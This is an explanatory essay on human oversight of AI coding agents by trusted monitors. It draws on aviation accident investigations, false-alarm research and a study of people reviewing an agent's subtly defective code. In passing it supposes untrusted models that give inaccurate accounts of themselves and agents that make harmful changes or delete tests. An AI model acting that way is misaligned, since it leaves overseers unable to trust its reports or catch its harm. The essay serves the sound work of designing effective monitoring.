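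A trusted monitor can keep part of the compact, since developers are confident that it won't deliberately work against them. It still has to get a person's attention at the right time, which is hard even for simple machines. If ice makes one wing lift less than the other, an autopilot can compensate without alerting the crew. They may learn of the problem only when the autopilot nears its limits and they suddenly have to take over. Designers usually respond by adding an alarm with a fixed threshold, but these tend to go off too early or too late. A monitor that flags a session only when its suspicion score passes a set value has the same weakness.

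*Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) examines where common ground between people and machines is most likely to fail in military teams. In one example, software plans to send an aircraft to identify a possibly hostile plane, but the operator orders the aircraft to patrol instead. The operator knows that someone has already targeted the plane, while the software receives only the order and may infer that the plane is harmless.

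The researchers consider two problems especially serious: people and machines often start with too little shared knowledge, and they perceive the situation differently. They based this ranking on their own experience, advice from other experts and official documents, so it is informed opinion. Accident investigations provide firmer evidence.

### A number with two meanings

On 20 January 1992, an Airbus A320 belonging to the French airline Air Inter flew into a mountain near Strasbourg, killing 87 of the 96 people on board. It should have been descending at about 800 feet a minute, but was descending at 3,300.

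The Ministry of Transport and Tourism's *Official Report into the accident on 20 January 1992 near Mont Sainte-Odile* (1993) describes an autopilot that let the pilot set a descent by angle, such as 3.3 degrees, or by vertical speed, such as 3,300 feet a minute. Both settings used the same knob and display window, which showed the angle as 3.3 and the vertical speed, in hundreds of feet a minute, as 33. Letters in the window indicated which setting was active, but the digits were three times as large.

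The investigators established that the descent began at the correct distance from the runway and that the crew didn't correct its rate. The autopilot was almost certainly controlling vertical speed at the time. The captain had worked out a descent angle of 3.3 degrees in his briefing before the approach.

The investigators couldn't be certain how the autopilot came to have the wrong rate, partly because the flight recorders didn't store what the window displayed. They thought it quite probable that the captain had confused the two settings or entered the wrong value. For example, he may have forgotten to switch from vertical speed to angle, or pressed an identical button near the knob by mistake. He may also have meant to set a vertical speed but entered the number from his briefing out of habit. They considered a fault in the control panel very improbable.

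Whatever the cause, the crew had about a minute to notice, and they had just become very busy. In the 20 seconds after the controller cleared them for the final approach, the captain asked for more flap, changed heading, started the descent and asked for the landing gear. Both pilots were concentrating on lining up with the runway because the plane had turned too tightly. The vertical speed indicator would have turned amber about 40 seconds before the crash. Twelve seconds later, the captain extended the airbrakes, so he had apparently noticed that the plane was going too fast but not that it was descending too fast.

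The investigators explained this by the pilots' mental picture of the flight. Information that contradicts such a picture has to be much more striking to be noticed than information that fits it. The pilots also had little experience with this type of aircraft (162 hours for the captain and 61 for the co-pilot) and may never have seen the amber warning before. The investigators acknowledged that their conclusions about the displays were subjective, but thought the novelty of the indicator mattered more than its design.

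The main flight display, where the crew had learned to check settings, repeated the selected heading, speed and altitude but not the descent value. Air Inter's manual required the pilots to call out changes of autopilot mode, but not the descent value. They also skipped many of the required calls, including a comparison of height and distance that would have shown they were too low.

Another misunderstanding had put the crew under pressure. They planned to approach the airport from one direction and then circle round to land from the other, while the controller expected a direct approach. Neither side noticed the difference until the plane was too high and fast for the direct approach. The controller then warned of a delay, and the crew changed their plan. The crew and the controller spoke the same technical language, but each had assumed that the other shared their plan.

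Oversight of AI can involve the same kind of ambiguity. If a monitor gives a change a suspicion score of 0.9, a reviewer may read this as a 90% chance of harm when it actually means that the change is more unusual than 90% of others. A dashboard may also show zero alerts both when the monitor found nothing and when it didn't run. In both cases, the number needs a label that people can't easily overlook.

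SA Technologies, which studies how people keep track of complex situations, describes a similar problem in the crash of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia. The pilots' map marked a radio beacon called Rozo with the letter R, so they entered R into the flight computer, but the computer's database used that letter for a different beacon. The crew had also taken a clearance to Cali as permission to fly there directly, and their entry removed an intermediate point from the route.

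The Strasbourg investigators also describe a conflict that every monitor faces. To check another pilot's work well, a pilot has to stay somewhat detached from it but also understand what the other is doing. Airlines try to achieve both by dividing up the tasks and having pilots call out important changes. Anthropic makes a similar compromise by hiding the agent's prose from its monitor.

After the crash, Air Inter stopped pairing two pilots who were both new to the A320. A developer could similarly avoid replacing an agent and its monitor at the same time.

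### Losing track of the machine

Pilots of automated aircraft can be confused about which setting is active. Sarter, in *Investigating Mode Errors on Automated Flight Decks*, dates the first reports of these *mode errors* on modern aircraft to the late 1980s. The main causes include poor feedback from the automation and pilots' inadequate understanding of how it works.

Researchers at Ohio State University studied these errors by asking pilots about problems with the flight management system, which plans and controls much of a flight, and by watching other pilots learn to use it. They then built the problems they had found into a simulated flight and tested 20 experienced pilots. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations, but they had gaps in their understanding that could matter in an unusual situation with little time.

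The cockpit often contained all the information the pilots needed, but they had to find it on several displays and put it together. They could also get the result they wanted without being able to explain why their input had produced it. Smooth routine operation was therefore weak evidence that they understood the system, just as months of using an agent without trouble are weak evidence that a developer understands it.

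The automation also helped pilots most when they had little to do, and required the most work from them during busy climbs and descents. Researchers call this *clumsy automation*. An alarm system for coding agents could be clumsy too if most of its alarms arrive just before a release, when agents are making many changes and reviewers are short of time.

People can also lose track of a situation because they have stopped taking part in it. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in 1995 with a navigation task in which an expert system, a program that gives specialist advice, eventually failed. People who understood the situation less well took longer to make decisions after the failure. The amount of control they had kept strongly affected their loss of awareness. Endsley and Kiris concluded that the most likely cause was the shift from actively processing information to passively receiving it.

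*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload*, a 1999 follow-up, tested 30 people on a simulated control task with different divisions of labour between person and machine. While the machine was working, performance improved most when it carried out the actions, but people who had handed over that part of the job recovered less well when it failed.

A developer can't have reviewers take part in every coding session, since the agent is meant to save that work. But these experiments suggest that a reviewer who first sees a session after an alarm starts at a disadvantage. In Claude Code, for example, the agent may have been working for hours when repeated blocks cause the tool to stop and prompt the user. The user then needs a short account of what the agent was trying to do, what it has already changed and which action the monitor blocked.

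### Whether it helps to show people more

If people lose track because a machine shows them too little, designers can show them more. Koen van de Merwe, Steven Mallam and Salman Nazir reviewed 17 experiments on *automation transparency*, which means letting operators see what a system is doing and why. Transparency tended to improve people's awareness and performance without adding to their workload, whether they were responding to a system's proposals or supervising it. The results varied between tasks and depended on how well designers had built the extra information into the main display. In the Strasbourg cockpit, the selected value was visible, but not on the display where the crew checked their other settings.

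Most of these systems did narrow jobs and reported on themselves accurately. An untrusted model's account of itself may be inaccurate, so these findings apply better to evidence the model didn't write, such as a list of the deleted tests generated by a program.

Even accurate information doesn't guarantee that a person and an AI system will do well together. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with an AI system did better than people alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people were better than the AI at the task, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. Explaining the AI's output made no clear difference.

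In trusted monitoring, a person who is worse than the monitor at recognising harmful changes may therefore dismiss correct alarms. This alone doesn't justify leaving the person out. The experiments measured task performance, but a developer may also want a person to decide because someone has to answer for stopping an important project. The developer should still measure whether reviewers improve on the monitor's verdicts, and could require a second opinion before anyone dismisses a serious alarm.

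### What a single alarm is worth

In the first section's calculation, 2% of sessions were bad and about a quarter of the alarms were correct. Seriously harmful actions should be much rarer. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and the monitor flags 90% of harmful actions and 1% of harmless ones. Out of a million actions, it flags 90 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only about 0.9% of its 10,089 alarms are correct.

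Even if the monitor caught all 100 harmful actions, the share of alarms that were real would rise only to 1.0%. The false alarm rate matters much more than the detection rate, as the table shows. The table assumes that the detection rate stays at 90% and that a person needs five minutes for each alarm.

| False alarm rate | Alarms per million actions | Share that are real | Time to review them all |
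|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,089 | 0.9% | 841 hours |
| 0.1% | 1,090 | 8.3% | 91 hours |
| 0.01% | 190 | 47% | 16 hours |

In practice, a stricter threshold would also lead to fewer detections. Another way to reduce false alarms is to have a second monitor check the first one's alarms. If the second monitor had the same error rates and its mistakes were independent, it would pass on 81 real alarms and about 100 false ones, so 45% of the alarms it passed on would be real. But two models' mistakes may overlap, and if the second monitor repeated half of the false alarms, only 1.6% would be real.

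Christopher Wickens and Stephen Dixon (2007) combined 35 results from 20 studies in which an imperfect automated system helped operators detect or diagnose problems. When the system was right less than about 70% of the time, people generally did worse with it than without it.

A developer can't apply the 70% figure directly to rare events. The monitor in the example is right about 99% of all actions, but 99% of its alarms are false. A monitor that never raised an alarm would be right 99.99% of the time. Reviewers see only the alarms, so the monitor seems to them to be almost always wrong.

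False alarms can also affect how people behave when there is no alarm. Researchers distinguish *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is carrying on when it doesn't. In an experiment by Dixon, Wickens and Jason McCarley (2007), a system prone to false alarms reduced both, while a system prone to misses seemed to reduce only reliance. So a developer who accepts many false alarms to catch more harm may get less protection than the detection rate suggests. If a monitor flags 90% of harmful actions but reviewers act on only 70% of those alarms, they stop 63% of the harmful actions.

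Organisations respond to false alarms as well. The plane that crashed near Strasbourg had no *ground proximity warning system*, which sounds an alarm when an aircraft comes dangerously close to the terrain. French rules didn't then require one, and Flight International reports that Air Inter had chosen not to install it because it produced many false alarms. The investigators concluded that this deprived the Strasbourg crew of a last warning. A developer who switches off a monitor because of its false alarms also loses its real warnings, and won't see the effect until a case occurs that the monitor would have caught.

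### What people do with a case in front of them

A reviewer who takes an alarm seriously and opens the change must still judge the code. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) studied how well people can do this with a coding agent's work. Thirty-six people with at least basic knowledge of Python each used an agent for six short programming tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others, it had an obvious defect, which made the automatic checks fail and produced a comment exposing the error. In the remaining two, it had a silent defect, and the checks passed. The instructions stated that the checks covered only basic functionality.

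People readily noticed the defects that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 (39%) of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had a result. The table shows their progress.

| What the person did | Silent-defect tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did more than run the required checks | 65 |
| Examined something specific to the task's requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 |
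| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

The other two fixes came about without a targeted test. The largest loss came from people who checked only in a general way. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds. A test with one charge and an equal refund would reveal this, because the balance should be zero, but rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its work might not. In five tasks, people produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise what it meant.

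People's confidence was a poor guide to whether they had fixed a defect. They rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect, and their average confidence was only slightly higher when they succeeded. A developer therefore can't assume that a reviewer who is sure a change is safe has checked the part that matters.

Time spent and self-rated thoroughness were more informative. People spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the defect and 5.8 minutes on the others, although some of the extra time must have gone into the repair. They also rated their checking as more thorough when they succeeded (4.14 out of 5, against 3.49 when they didn't). These ratings were useful mainly for comparing one person's tasks with each other, because people used the scale differently. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish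 success from failure.

More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects. Beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, though these percentages are rough because only six beginners and seven advanced programmers took part. Experience with AI agents had no measurable effect. If the pattern holds, developers should choose reviewers for their knowledge of the code rather than their experience with agents.

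An obvious defect seemed to make people more careful for a short time. They fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after an obvious one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. This fits the idea that a single success can restore trust, but the 1 of 11 figure comes from only six people. Across all tasks, people did about equally well whether the silent defect came before or after the obvious one (39% and 40%).

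Feedback may have had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed participants how well their solutions had done. The share of silent defects that participants fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. They didn't check more often in the second half, but their checks were better aimed. Practice could also explain part of the improvement, since everyone had already done three tasks by then.

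These results suggest two ways to help people judge escalated cases. A monitor could identify the requirement that the agent appears to have broken and propose a test for it, which would address the step where most people failed. A developer could also add known bad cases to the reviewers' queue and tell reviewers afterwards which ones they had missed. In the example with 10,089 alarms, adding 1,000 such cases would raise the share of bad cases in the queue from 0.9% to 9.8%. This would add 83 hours of work, and reviewers might learn to recognise the planted cases if they looked artificial.

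The study by Dissanayake and colleagues probably makes oversight look easier than it is in some ways, because the programs were short, while a real change may span dozens of files, and participants didn't have to deal with a stream of false alarms. It probably also makes oversight look harder in other ways, because participants had no personal stake in the code, and one said the tasks felt too unimportant to deserve much effort. The overall success rate of 39% also depends on which defects the researchers planted, since the rates for individual defects ranged from 8% to 75%.

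### How much carries over to a monitor that is a model

A model doesn't get bored, and if it starts afresh with each transcript, earlier successes can't make it careless. The findings about fading vigilance and passive watching are therefore better evidence about the people who receive alarms than about the monitor.

The Strasbourg crew's fixation on lining up with the runway has a counterpart in models, which can leave out a dangerous finding when someone asks them about something else. Models can also confuse what a number means, because this confusion arises when two parties use different conventions, which can happen even if the reader never tires. A model may be even more prone to it than a pilot, who can look out of the window for more evidence, because a model has no second source of evidence unless developers provide one.

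Base rates affect every monitor, human or AI, and become less favourable as agents improve. If harmful actions become half as common and the monitor stays the same, the share of its alarms that are real falls by about half, to 0.45% in the example. Reviewers would then have even less reason to take an alarm seriously, although the remaining harmful actions might be just as damaging.

Although false alarms don't annoy a model, they can still make it less watchful by leading reviewers to dismiss real alarms. Suppose reviewers wrongly dismiss half of the 90 real alarms, and the developer trains the next version of the monitor on their verdicts. That version would learn from 45 harmful actions labelled "harmless". A developer who trains on reviewers' verdicts should first have someone else recheck a sample of the dismissed alarms.

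Aviation is also a favourable case because pilots know how to interpret their instruments. Either pilot near Strasbourg could have recognised 3,300 feet a minute as a dangerous rate of descent on that approach if he had taken in the number. A person who reviews a stronger model's work may lack the equivalent knowledge. That reviewer would need a test to run or access to someone who knows the code, as well as better displays and fewer false alarms.
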